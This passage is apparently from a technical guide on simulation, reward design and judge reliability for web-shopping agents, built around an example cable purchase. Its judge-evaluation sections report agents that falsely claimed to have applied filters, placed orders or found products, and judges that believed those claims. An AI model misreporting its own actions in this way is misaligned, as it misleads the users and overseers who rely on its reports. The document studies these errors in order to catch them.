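A safer method is to merge the duplicates and average their scores. The number of proposals can then break ties, which is how Kim and colleagues use it.

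The evidence for merging is slight. On 155 WebArena tasks, it raised the number completed from 82 to 84. Merging also keeps the search from exploring duplicates, so the gain may not come from adding up the scores.

The same test is a reason to doubt the value of a prompted judge. The agent completed 83 tasks when it generated one checked action per page, and 82 when it generated several and had to choose among them. In Kim and colleagues' test, choosing among five candidates with a prompted judge and a checklist increased the number of completed tasks by one. Generating alternatives seems to help very little unless the judge can rank them well.

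### Simulating the result of an action

A program can also score an action indirectly, by having one model, called a world model, predict the next page and then having a judge score the prediction. For the "Continue" button at the checkout, the world model might write "the shop shows a summary of the order with a button to confirm it". The judge can then compare this prediction with those for all the other candidate actions before the program takes any of them.

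WebDreamer (Gu and colleagues, 2024) was an early system of this kind. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it prompts GPT-4o to describe the page that each candidate action would produce, and can then propose and simulate further actions. A judge scores the imagined results, and the agent carries out the most promising first action. Gu and colleagues found that short descriptions of what would change worked about as well as predicted HTML for short simulations, but their usefulness declined fastest as the simulations grew longer.

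*R-WOM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested how far such predictions can be trusted. Three models saw a page, an action and two possible next pages, one real and one similar-looking. They picked the real one 77–86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the models planned whole tasks, only 50–65% of their plans matched the real procedure for that site or program. With a relevant tutorial in the prompt, 85–95% did.

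Their system, R-WoM, therefore adds tutorials to the simulation. At each step, it works like this:

1. The agent proposes one action if it is confident and several if it is not. A model removes duplicates.
2. For each action, the world model imagines the next few steps, using tutorials that the program retrieved at the start of the task.
3. A model compares all the imagined runs and ranks them against each other, because separate scores often fail to distinguish several plausible runs.
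4. The agent carries out the first action of the best run, and the cycle starts again on the real page.

Mei and colleagues compared R-WoM with three other agents, including their own version of WebDreamer, on 113 WebArena tasks for which tutorials existed:

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tutorials or simulation | 21.8% | 27.7% | 28.9% |
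| Tutorials only | 22.4% | 30.7% | 32.8% |
| Simulation only (WebDreamer) | 24.5% | 29.8% | 31.9% |
| Both (R-WoM) | 28.5% | 33.2% | 34.6% |

Simulation alone added two to three points. For the stronger Claude model, most of R-WoM's gain came from reading the tutorials, and simulation added only 1.8 points more, or about two tasks. Qwen gained much more from combining the two. The choice of tasks also favours R-WoM, which relies on tutorials that many small shops don't have.

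On desktop tasks without existing tutorials, WebDreamer scored slightly lower than an agent without simulation with Claude 3.7 or Claude 4 Sonnet, and half a point higher with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. After Mei and colleagues had a model write tutorials from recorded runs, R-WoM still scored 3.5 points higher than the agent without simulation with all three models.

WebDreamer's success rate stopped improving after about two simulated steps, and R-WoM's after about three. Prediction errors build up because each simulated page is predicted from the one before it. For the cable task, a designer could simulate the next click or two from the checkout page, but a simulation of the whole purchase from the home page would probably be unreliable.

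### Agents that run their own simulations

WebDreamer and R-WoM run the simulation as a fixed part of the search. Another option is to give the agent a simulator as a tool and let the agent decide when to use it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, January 2026) reported that agents do this badly.

One study tested nine models on two grid games, a navigation task and a robot-arm task. Before taking an action, the agent could try it in a simulator that exactly copied the environment. The simulator's predictions were therefore correct, whereas a model that predicts web pages can be wrong.

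Access to the simulator lowered the average success rates of six models by four to eight percentage points each. Llama 4 Maverick's rate fell the most, from 35% to 27%. One model's rate stayed the same, GPT-5's rose by one point, and GPT-5-mini's rose by two.

Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in almost every task, GPT-5 in 21% of tasks and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 7%. Runs with more simulator calls tended to succeed less often, perhaps partly because agents simulate more when a task is hard. Requiring simulation lowered average success rates further.

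The predictions were correct, so the problem must have been how the agents used them. Many agents got stuck in loops or kept planning without making progress. Qian and colleagues also describe agents that simulate only their first guess and treat a plausible result as confirmation that the guess was right. They recommend simulating several options and comparing the results.

GPT-5 did improve from 77% to 89% on FrozenLake, a game where the agent has to cross a grid without falling through the ice. Of the four tasks, this is the closest to an irreversible purchase, since one bad step can ruin the run. But Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 61% to 45% on the same game.

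None of these tasks involved websites, so the study is only indirect evidence about shopping agents. It does suggest letting a search program, rather than the agent, control the simulations. At the checkout, the program can simulate every candidate action, have a judge compare the results once, and then stop, so the agent can't keep simulating "Place order" until it gets a favorable result.

### What a predicted page can't show

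A world model predicts a plausible page from its prompt and its general knowledge of websites, without access to the shop's records. If the user asked for delivery to their home address, the predicted confirmation page may well show that address even if the account still defaults to an old office address. The judge would then approve the order based on a detail the world model made up.

Other consequences never appear on the next page at all, even if the prediction is perfect:

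| Consequence | What the predicted page might show | How the agent could find out |
|---|---|---|
| The cable goes to the old office | The home address | Read the real checkout page |
| Delivery costs $4 | A typical charge, or none | Read the real total |
| An earlier click already placed the order | An ordinary confirmation | Check the order history |
| The purchase starts a paid membership | "Thank you for your order" | Read the terms before ordering |
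| The seller reads a message and acts on it | "Message sent" | It can't know in advance |

A predicted page can also be very close to the real one in wording and meaning but omit a fact the agent needs, such as the product it is looking for. A less similar prediction that includes the product can lead to the right next action. According to Li and colleagues, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a world model by checking whether another agent's next action would be as likely after the predicted page as after the real one.

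Better training data may help too. WebWorld, another 2026 system in Li and colleagues' survey, learned from 1.06 million recorded runs on real websites. It could plausibly learn from them that many shops add delivery charges at checkout, but not which address this user saved three years ago.

Simulation is more useful for working out what kind of action a button performs than for checking the details of a particular order. If the world model predicts that clicking "Continue" will complete the purchase, the program should hold back the click, even if the label looks harmless. If the model predicts only a summary page, the program should still apply its usual checks, because the prediction could be wrong and the click could place the order.

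## Checking a finished step and scoring progress

Once the agent has carried out a subplan, a judge can examine the real page instead of a predicted one. In *Plan-MCTS*, the judge scores whether the agent did what the subplan described and how close it now is to the user's goal. *Plan-MCTS* multiplies the two scores to get the subplan's reward.

### Two questions about each subplan

Step verification answers the question about the subplan with a yes (1) or a no (0). The judge receives the subplan, the agent's actions, and a screenshot and text outline of the page before and after. It then checks four things:

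1. The history contains no system errors.
2. If the agent ended the task with a message to the user, the message contains some information and isn't a refusal.
3. The agent performed the actions in the subplan.
4. The two pages show visible evidence that the actions worked.

For this check, the judge doesn't receive the user's instruction, so a subplan like "select the first saved address" can pass even if the first address is the old office.

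The checks can also fail a step that worked. If the agent's first click on the sort menu times out and its second succeeds, the history still contains the timeout error. A subplan such as "read the delivery charge on this page" makes no visible change, and some shops save an address without showing any message.

For the progress score, the judge does receive the user's instruction, along with the earlier subplans and their grades. It then picks one of five grades:

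- **A:** the task is complete.
- **B:** the agent is almost finished, with one or two steps left.
- **C:** the agent is on track.
- **D:** it is unclear whether the subplan helped.
- **E:** the agent is stuck, has hit an error or has moved backwards.

The program converts the grades into numbers from 0 to 1 and averages several separate ratings. *Plan-MCTS* does not specify the value of each grade or the number of ratings. If the grades were evenly spaced from 1 for A to 0 for E, ratings of B, B, C, C and D would average 0.55.

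The reward is then:

R = step verification × progress score

The progress prompt uses one grade for both how close the agent is to the goal and how much the subplan contributed. Suppose the agent opens a menu on the filtered results page and then closes it. The agent is as close to a purchase as before, which suggests a C, but the subplan achieved nothing, which suggests a D. The prompt should define progress as only one of these. To reward only the contribution, the program could subtract the previous page's score from the new one, although the difference between two noisy scores is noisier than either score.

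### Product, sum and minimum

The table shows the effect of multiplying the two scores for three subplans from the cable task. It uses their mean instead of their sum, which keeps the scale from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking.

| Subplan | What happened | Step | Progress | Product | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by price | The $6.49 cable came first | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
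| Open the shop's guide to cable types | The guide opened but didn't help | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Change the delivery address to home | The agent chose the home address but never pressed "Save" | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The mean scores the cable guide too high. With equal weights, every completed subplan scores at least 0.5 and every uncompleted one at most 0.5, so the agent can earn a decent reward by completing easy, pointless steps. Giving progress 70% of the weight lowers the guide's score to 0.37 but raises the unsaved address's score to 0.56. The program might then continue from a checkout page that only appears to have the right address.

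The product and the minimum of the step verification and progress scores are identical as long as verification is either 0 or 1. They differ only if the program averages several verdicts. If three of five verdicts are "yes", verification is 0.6, and with progress at 0.7 the product is 0.42 and the minimum is 0.6. Raising progress to 0.9 raises the product to 0.54 but leaves the minimum at 0.6, so the product gives the search more information.

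The product can also misrank subplans. The address change needs only one more click, yet it scores below the useless guide. *Plan-MCTS* relies on its repair step to fix subplans like the address change.

### Removing one part of the reward

*Plan-MCTS* tested the search with only one of the two scores. The full system completed 51.5% of the tasks. With step verification alone, success fell to 47.6% and the average path grew from 7.8 to 8.9 steps, because the agent got stuck in loops of steps it could carry out but that made no progress. In the cable task, it might sort by price, then by rating, then by price again, and earn a 1 each time. This version also used about half as much of its search budget (13.7 compared with 28.3), perhaps because a perfect score for every completed step made other branches look unnecessary.

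With the progress score alone, the agent also completed fewer tasks than the full system, and budget use rose to 51.3. The judge gave good scores to branches whose subplans the agent hadn't completed, so the program kept expanding them. The average path was still 7.8 steps long, which suggests the extra searching didn't find shorter routes. The extra branches waste computing power on a benchmark, but on a live shop one of them might place an order from the checkout page with the unsaved address.

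As with the repair test, the team doesn't name the model or the tasks. The 51.5% matches none of the system's overall WebArena results, so the test may have used only some of the tasks. A drop of 3.9 points would be about 32 tasks out of 812, but only six out of 155, so the success rates are fairly weak evidence for the two-part reward. The changes in budget use are much larger and fit the team's explanation. But the test didn't try adding the two scores or taking the lower one, so it supports using both scores but doesn't show that multiplying them is best.

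Other tree searches also do worse when one of their two checks is removed. *MASTER* (2025) presents a search that validates each result before assessing it, and tests it on tasks that include WebShop, a simulated online shop. Removing either step significantly reduced performance. However, the version without assessment used random initial rewards, so that comparison partly measures the harm done by random scores. *ToolTree* (2026) presents a search for agents that call software tools, which prunes options both before and after trying them. Turning off either kind of pruning made the search expand more branches.

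### Other ways to combine the signals

Scoring methods for web agents differ mainly in whether failing one check can cancel success on others. Koh and colleagues' judge gives a single combined verdict. Web-Shepherd averages its checklist items, so the other items can outweigh a wrong address. In *Plan-MCTS*, a failed step verification cancels all credit for progress.

*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents trained to operate screens, reports a trend towards rewards with several tiers and attributes it to a tension between reliability and scale. The survey sorts rewards into fixed rules, scores from a language-model judge, and scores from a trained reward model. Fixed rules can use evidence such as a new page address, an altered page structure or a confirmed database transaction.

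A designer could verify much of a step with fixed rules. After "sort by price", a rule can confirm that the menu is set to "price: low to high" and that prices rise down the page. A judge would then check only what the rules can't, such as whether a product is a cable or an adapter. Hu and colleagues caution that this kind of evidence can still be incomplete, unreliable or open to gaming.

A sum makes more sense in training than in a search. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, trained a robot-control model with this reward:

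reward = environment's reward + λ × progress score

The constant λ sets the weight of the progress score, which is added to the environment's reward. If the environment gives 0 for every failed attempt, multiplying the two would also give 0, and the model couldn't learn which failures came close. The progress score also helps a search on a live shop by showing that the unsaved address was nearly right, but the search must still treat the address as unsaved.

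### How much information a progress score holds

With only five grades, many branches will get the same one. Kwok and colleagues studied this problem by having a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare one correct and one incorrect attempt at a coding task 100 times.

| Method | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Incorrect attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score from 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Average over the probabilities of the five scores | 69 | 0 | 31 |
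| The same with 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

A program that broke the 88 ties at random would pick the correct attempt about 56 times in total, so the probabilities help, but they also replace some ties with wrong rankings. During exploration, the benefit outweighs these errors because the program has to try something next and can go back. Before a purchase, a tie is useful because the program could respond by asking the user.

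Averaging repeated ratings improves accuracy only slightly. Kwok and colleagues found that averaging 16 ratings instead of using one raised the share of coding-attempt pairs the judge ranked correctly from 74.7% to 77.5%. Averaging reduces random variation but doesn't correct consistent errors, such as a judge overlooking the office address every time.

Splitting the question improved accuracy a little more. Separate ratings for the task's requirements, the output and signs of errors were 75.2–76.4% accurate on their own and 78.3% when averaged. For the cable task, a designer could ask separately about the product, the total and the address.

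Progress scores also tend to rise during runs that fail. Kwok and colleagues measured how closely the order of the scores matched the order of the steps, where 1 means the scores rose at every step. The average was 0.848 for successful coding runs and 0.769 for failed ones. This measure ignores the size of each rise, so a failed run whose scores rose only from 0.10 to 0.15 could still get a 1. Even so, a rising score is poor evidence that the agent is doing the task correctly. In the cable task, the score could rise steadily from the search box to the checkout even if the agent chose the wrong cable.

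These results come from coding tasks, where the judge reads commands and their output. A judge that interprets screenshots may do better or worse.

### Lenient grading at the end of the task

Under the *Plan-MCTS* progress prompt, the judge should treat the task as functionally complete when a subplan finishes it, and lean heavily towards an A if the agent's message to the user is relevant. The judge should avoid C, D and E unless the message is "completely hallucinated". With evenly spaced grades, a relevant but wrong answer therefore earns at least 0.75.

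Step verification does little to correct this. When the step is a final message, it checks whether the agent gave an informative answer, and a wrong answer can easily be informative.

Suppose the agent orders the $6.49 cable for delivery to the old office and reports, "I've ordered the cheapest cable with at least four stars." The message is relevant, so the judge should give it an A or a B. A correct checkout page with the home address selected still has a step left, so it can earn a B at most, which means the wrong order scores at least as well.

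The rule therefore makes the judge more likely to pass failed steps or runs as successes (false positives), and it does so on the last step, where no later check is likely to catch them. Even after a purchase, a low grade could lead the program to warn the user instead of reporting success, while the shop still allows a change of address.

The team doesn't explain the rule, but it makes sense for a benchmark. WebArena gives 0 for either a wrong answer or no answer, so the agent loses nothing by answering. The evidence may also be spread over several pages. A judge that receives only the pages before and after the last subplan might reject a correct price comparison because it can't check the other prices.

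In an invented example, 50 of an agent's 100 final answers are right. A lenient judge accepts 49 of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones, while a strict judge accepts 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones. If the agent submits only accepted answers, it scores 49% on WebArena with the lenient judge and 40% with the strict one. But with the lenient judge, users receive 40 wrong answers instead of 10.

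The team didn't test the prompt without this rule, so its effect on the success rate is unknown. For a live shop, a designer should remove the rule and have the judge cite evidence for the product, the rating, the total and the address. If the judge can't find the evidence, the agent can open the order details to look for it.

### The cost of a strict gate

Step verification works as a gate, because the program expands a page only if the subplan passes or the repair step succeeds. This stops many bad branches, but it can also stop good ones. If each correct step has a 90% chance of passing and the errors are independent, the chance that five correct steps all pass is:

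0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

If a judge wrongly rejected 10% of correct steps, independently of one another, about 41% of correct five-step runs would fail at least one check. *Plan-MCTS* averages several ratings for the progress score but describes only one verdict for step verification, even though that verdict can cancel the whole reward. Repeating the verdict might be a better use of the judge than repeating the progress rating. Repair also helps because it gives the subplan another chance to pass.

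| Method | Chance that a correct step passes | Chance that five correct steps pass |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 90% | 59% |
| Majority of three independent verdicts | 97.2% | 87% |
| One verdict, then a repair that passes 90% of the time | 99% | 95% |
| One verdict, then a repair that passes 50% of the time | 95% | 77% |

The last row is probably more realistic than the one above it. If the judge rejected the step because the shop shows no message after saving an address, a second attempt won't produce a message either.

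A wrong rejection doesn't always make the task fail. The planner proposes three ways to reach each objective, so another branch may succeed. Averaging the rewards also reduces the effect of a wrong rejection on a subplan that the program has visited before. If the subplan has averaged 0.6 over six visits, a wrongly assigned 0 lowers the average only to 0.51, but on a first visit it makes the average 0.

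Because a repair can repeat an action that worked, the program should check the cart before it repairs a rejected "add to cart" step.

A softer gate could keep some of the progress score after a failure. If the program multiplies that score by 0.3 instead of 0, the unsaved address gets 0.24. This places it above the cable guide at 0.1 and below the sorted results at 0.6, which is probably how a person would rank them.

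Even a soft gate should penalize failure. In *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (2026), a search for answers to factual questions reached 64.9% accuracy with a penalty for failures and 57.1% without it. Removing the penalty lowered accuracy more than removing any other single component, although the result without it varied widely over three runs (±5.7 points). A designer could use the soft gate while the agent compares cables, then require the product, total and address to all pass before the agent places the order.

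### Side effects that neither score measures

Suppose the subplan is "add the $6.49 cable to the cart". The agent clicks the button, a pop-up offers a two-year warranty for $3, and the agent accepts it. The cable is in the cart, so step verification gives a 1. The agent is near the checkout, so the progress score might be 0.75. The reward would then also be 0.75, the same as for a cart without the warranty.

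The judge has evidence of the warranty in the action history and perhaps on the page. But step verification checks whether the agent did what the subplan described, not whether it did anything else. It could also miss a newsletter subscription, a saved payment card or an extra message to the seller.

Safe backtracking, which Dihan and colleagues recommend for avoiding side effects, wouldn't prevent this one, because the agent added the warranty while moving forward.

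A third score could cover such changes. Let *v* be the severity of the unrequested changes, from 0 for none to 1 for an irreversible one. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) uses a penalty of this shape for customer-support agents, where *v* measures rule violations. Applied to web agents, it would give:

R = step × progress × (0.4 + 0.6(1 − v))

The penalty can remove up to 60% of the reward. But if step verification fails, the reward is 0 with or without side effects. The program then can't distinguish a harmless failure from one that also sent the seller a message. Subtracting the penalty avoids this:

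R = step × progress − λv

Here are both formulas with λ = 0.5:

| What the agent did | Step | Progress | v | Multiplied penalty | Subtracted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added only the cable | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Added the cable and the warranty | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Failed to save the address | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed to save the address and messaged the seller | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | −0.50 |

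Under either formula, removing the warranty from the cart raises the reward back to 0.75, which steers the search toward removing it. Subtracting the penalty produces negative rewards, so the designer would have to adjust the exploration constant for the wider range of rewards.

The program shouldn't rely on the judge alone to estimate *v*. It can compare the cart and saved addresses before and after the subplan, and list the requests the browser sent. The judge then only has to decide which of those changes the user asked for. The program still needs to check for irreversible actions before each click.

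## Measuring how often the judge is wrong

Tests of the same judging method can give very different results. In *WebVoyager*, He, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that reads images, judge 300 finished web tasks. Its verdicts matched people's 85.3% of the time. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested the same method with GPT-4o and found that it passed 45% of the failed runs in one dataset and 60% in another. To estimate how often a judge would pass a cable order sent to the old office, a designer needs to know what each figure measures.

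### Comparing verdicts with people's labels

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of finished runs, regardless of the judge's verdicts.
2. Give at least two people the instruction, the actions and the screenshots, but not the verdict. They decide whether each run succeeded, and a third person settles disagreements.
3. Count the runs in a two-by-two table of labels and verdicts.
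4. Compute the error rates from the table.

Suppose an agent attempts 200 shopping tasks on a copy of a shop, and people find that 60 of the runs succeeded:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| Real failure | 63 | 77 | 140 |
| Total | 114 | 86 | 200 |

The table gives four measures:

- **Recall**, the share of real successes that the judge passes, is 51/60, or 85%.
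- **The false positive rate**, the share of real failures that the judge passes, is 63/140, or 45%.
- **Precision**, the share of the judge's passes that are real successes, is 51/114. This is also 45%, by coincidence.
- **Agreement**, the share of runs on which the judge and the people give the same answer, is (51 + 77)/200, or 64%.

Agreement is the easiest to misread. A judge that failed every run would agree with people 70% of the time here, which beats the judge in the table, even though it would be useless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected from chance:

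κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge passes 57% of the runs and people pass 30%, so chance agreement is 0.57 × 0.30 + 0.43 × 0.70 = 0.472. Observed agreement is 0.64, so kappa is (0.64 − 0.472)/(1 − 0.472), or about 0.32. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that fails every run would get 0.

Kappa treats false positives and false negatives alike, so it is a reasonable summary of the judge's errors but a poor guide when the agent is making purchases. For a live shop, a designer should look first at the false positive rate and precision.

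### How many runs to label

A small audit leaves a lot of uncertainty about how often a judge is wrong. *ANCHOR* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to filter training data for agents that operate desktop software. People checked 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with the judge on 87. The 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate is 79.0% to 92.2%, so the judge could be wrong on anywhere from about one run in 13 to one in five. Halving the width of that interval would take an audit of about 400 runs.

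Estimating the false positive rate takes even more labelling, because only failed runs count towards it. The 140 failures in the invented table only narrow the rate to between about 37% and 53%. If a judge passed none of 100 failed runs, its true rate could still be about 4%. Runs of nearly identical tasks also add less information than the same number of runs on different tasks, since the judge may make the same mistake on all of them.

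The sample should include the kinds of runs the designer worries about. A judge may be good at checking price comparisons but bad at noticing a wrong delivery address, and a random sample with only three purchases won't reveal that. The designer can label extra purchases, as long as they report those results separately or weight them to match purchases' normal share of runs.

### From error rates to precision

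Precision depends on the agent as well as the judge. Let π be the share of runs that really succeed, t the judge's recall and f its false positive rate. Out of all runs, a share πt are successes that the judge passes, and a share (1 − π)f are failures that it passes. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

With a recall of 85%, the formula gives these values:

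| False positive rate | Precision if 30% of runs succeed | Precision if 60% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 74% |
| 22% | 62% | 85% |
| 2% | 95% | 98% |

A judge's precision is therefore higher when the agent succeeds more often. On harder tasks, its precision falls even if its false positive rate stays the same, because there are more failures for it to pass. To reach 90% precision, the judge can pass only about 4% of failures when 30% of runs succeed, compared with 14% when 60% succeed.

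The formula also shows why one number from an audit isn't enough. Wei and colleagues drew their 100 runs "after verification", which may mean that they sampled only runs the judge had passed. If so, 87% is the judge's precision. With an assumed recall of 85%, the false positive rate would then be about 5% if 30% of the original runs had succeeded, and about 30% if 70% had.

Their judge also had an easier job than a shopping judge would, because when an agent drifted from its task, a model could rewrite the task to fit what the agent had done. Under that rule, an agent that bought the sponsored $14.99 cable might get credit for the task "buy a sponsored cable". A shopping judge would have to check the purchase against the user's original instruction.

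An agreement rate alone does not show which kind of error a judge makes more often. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.0% agreement with people for programs that inspect the state of desktop applications. The disagreements could be mostly failures that the programs wrongly passed or mostly successes that they wrongly rejected.

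### AgentRewardBench

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is the first large comparison of judges for web agents. It contains 1,302 runs from agents built on four models, on five benchmarks that include WebArena and VisualWebArena. Six experts labelled the runs for success, side effects and repetitive loops. On one agent's WebArena runs, a second expert agreed with the first about success 89.3% of the time.

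None of the 12 judges tested reached 70% precision. The best was GPT-4o, which received the final page's accessibility tree and the agent's actions and reasoning. Its precision was 69.8% and its recall was 83.1%. About 27% of the runs succeeded, so the formula implies a false positive rate of roughly 14%. Although this judge was not especially lenient, about 30% of the runs it passed had failed, because the agents failed so often.

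The errors that Lù and colleagues describe would matter in a shop:

- An agent had to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. It put the cereal in the cart and stopped, and the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.
- An agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then claimed in its reasoning that it had applied it. The judge believed the claim.
- An agent opened the wrong product after misreading the layout of the page. The judge accepted the agent's description of where the product was.

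In the last two cases, the judge relied on the agent's own account. An agent that mistakenly reports that it has changed the delivery address could mislead a judge in the same way.

Judges were far worse at detecting side effects. GPT-4o mini caught between 32% and 76% of the runs with side effects, depending on its input, but only about 7% of the runs it flagged had any. This is another reason to check the cart and saved addresses directly.

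### Rule-based checks reject valid runs

The programs that benchmarks use to score runs make the opposite error, rejecting runs that succeeded. In AgentRewardBench, their precision was 83.8%, higher than any of the 12 judges', but their recall was only 55.9%. In one WebArena task, an agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. It answered correctly in a full sentence, but the program rejected the answer because it was not exactly "Acadia National Park".

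Experts passed 42.3% of the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs and 33.3% of the Qwen2.5-VL agent's, while the rules passed 25.6% and 29.5%, so the rules ranked the two agents in the wrong order. A search method could gain a few points because its answers are closer to the expected wording. Small differences between methods on WebArena, including those in earlier sections, are therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

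The experts' labels are open to dispute too. Rosset and colleagues had one expert recheck 30 of the runs that AgentRewardBench labels as successes, and that expert considered eight to be failures. In one of the eight, the agent was asked to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but opened one with a mobile screenshot. With 30 runs, the true share of labelled successes that are failures could be anywhere from 14% to 44%, and it depends on how strictly a reader interprets the instructions. This share is one minus the labels' precision, because its denominator is the labelled successes, although Rosset and colleagues call it a false positive rate.

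### WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge

The judge in *WebVoyager* receives the instruction, the agent's final answer and the screenshots, but not the list of actions, and returns one verdict. Its agreement with people rose with more screenshots, from 75.3% with only the last one to 85.3% with all of them, and kappa rose from 0.51 to 0.70.

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested this judge on longer runs by newer agents, including OpenAI's Operator. Agreement was only 73.9% with GPT-4o as the judge and 78.7% with OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. The paper traces many of the judge's errors to final answers in which the agent claimed something that hadn't happened. Agreement also fell as runs got longer. Operator's runs often exceeded 100 screenshots, which may be too many for a model to examine at once.

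Their alternative, WebJudge, ignores the final answer and works in three steps:

1. A model lists the key requirements in the instruction. For the cable task, these would include the rating, the price and the home address.
2. It describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps those above a threshold.
3. It gives a verdict based on the requirements, the selected screenshots and the full list of actions.

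With o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, averaged over six agents that each attempted 300 tasks on live websites. On AgentRewardBench, it reached 82.0% precision, while earlier judges had not exceeded 70%. But it achieved this partly by marking more runs as failures. For one agent on office tasks, people counted 18.4% of the runs as successes and WebJudge counted 3.5%.

A judge can estimate an agent's overall success rate accurately and still get many individual runs wrong. WebJudge estimated Operator's success rate at 58.3%, close to the 61.3% that people found, but its verdicts differed from theirs on 16.3% of the runs. The overall rates were close because its mistaken passes and mistaken failures nearly cancelled out. This accuracy is good enough for comparing agents, but not for deciding whether a particular order went to the right address.

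### How the Universal Verifier works

Rosset and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft Research, built the Universal Verifier in April 2026 to reduce false positives. It judges a finished run roughly as follows:

1. From the user's instruction alone, a model writes a rubric, a list of criteria worth a set number of points each.
2. A model rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion. The program keeps the most relevant few for each criterion, so a brief glimpse of the delivery address can count even if it appeared 40 screenshots before the end.
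3. A model scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's actions and text and then with the screenshots. Differences between the two can reveal claims that the agent made up. If the screenshots contradict the agent, the screenshots decide.
4. A separate pass looks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in the cart.
5. A final step decides whether the user's goal was achieved.

The model writes the rubric before it sees the run because, in early versions, it tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met. Those versions also invented requirements, such as deducting points for missing web links that nobody had asked for. The rubric now has to follow the instruction, and its criteria have to be independent, so an agent that misreads a cable's rating doesn't lose points again for putting the "wrong" cable in the cart.

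The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned:

process score = points earned / points available

Both totals include only criteria that apply. If the user names a backup cable to buy in case the first is sold out, the criterion for the backup counts only if the first was sold out. The outcome is a separate yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

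The process score excuses problems outside the agent's control, but the outcome doesn't. Here is how the two would treat several endings to the cable task:

| What happened | Process score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The right cable is on its way to the home address | High | Success |
| The site blocked the agent, which reported the problem clearly | High | Failure |
| The order went to the old office | Reduced | Failure |
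| The agent ordered the right cable and an unrequested warranty | Reduced | Failure |
| The agent said it had ordered the cable but hadn't | Reduced | Failure |

The designer of a shopping agent should also state whether a request to buy something counts as permission to complete the purchase. Under the verifier's guidelines, stopping before a purchase is correct if the user hasn't given permission and a failure if they have. "Order the cheapest cable" could count as permission, in which case the verifier would fail an agent that stops to confirm the address. But in one of Rosset and colleagues' examples, the user asked the agent to buy a face wash and the rubric still required it to stop before the final purchase. The example also suggests that their test data may contain few completed orders.

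The verifier made 65 model calls for a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, although most of the calls can run at the same time.

### Its error rates

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, a benchmark they built from two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. In-house experts labelled the 140 internal runs, and people hired through the company Browserbase labelled the other 106. The table compares the verifier's outcome verdicts with these labels. The last column gives the precision calculated with the formula, using success rates of about 58% for the internal runs and 16% for the Browserbase runs, which are implied by the published figures.

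| Runs | Judge and model | False positive rate | Recall | Kappa | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 76% | 0.31 | 70% |
| Internal | WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 67% | 0.44 | 81% |
| Internal | Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 68% | 0.64 | 99% |
| Browserbase | WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 60% | 88% | 0.13 | 22% |
| Browserbase | WebJudge, o4-mini | 40% | 88% | 0.26 | 30% |
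| Browserbase | Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 8% | 69% | 0.58 | 62% |

The Universal Verifier passed far fewer failed runs than the other two on both sets. It also rejected almost a third of the successful runs. Because only 17 of the 106 Browserbase runs succeeded, more than a third of the runs it passed there had failed, even with a false positive rate of 8%.

The 1% figure is uncertain because the internal set has only about 59 failed runs. The verifier passed at most one of them in a typical trial, and the true rate could plausibly be 6% or higher. The team also used this set to compare versions of the verifier during development, which tends to make the final version look better than it is. For both reasons, the 8% figure is the better guide to new runs.

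If a process score of at least 0.8 counts as a pass, the verifier's false positive rate for process was 4% on the internal runs and 20% on the Browserbase runs, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.43. Two Browserbase annotators also agreed with each other less on process (kappa 0.45) than on outcomes (0.57).

### The design and the model both matter

The older judges used older models, so Rosset and colleagues also ran them with GPT-5.2. They conclude that the stronger model helped only modestly and that the verifier's advantage comes from its design. They also ran their own verifier with weaker models, which makes it possible to compare the designs on the internal runs with the same model:

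| Model | Older judge | Its false positive rate | Its kappa | Universal Verifier's false positive rate | Universal Verifier's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | WebVoyager's | 45% | 0.31 | 36% | 0.53 |
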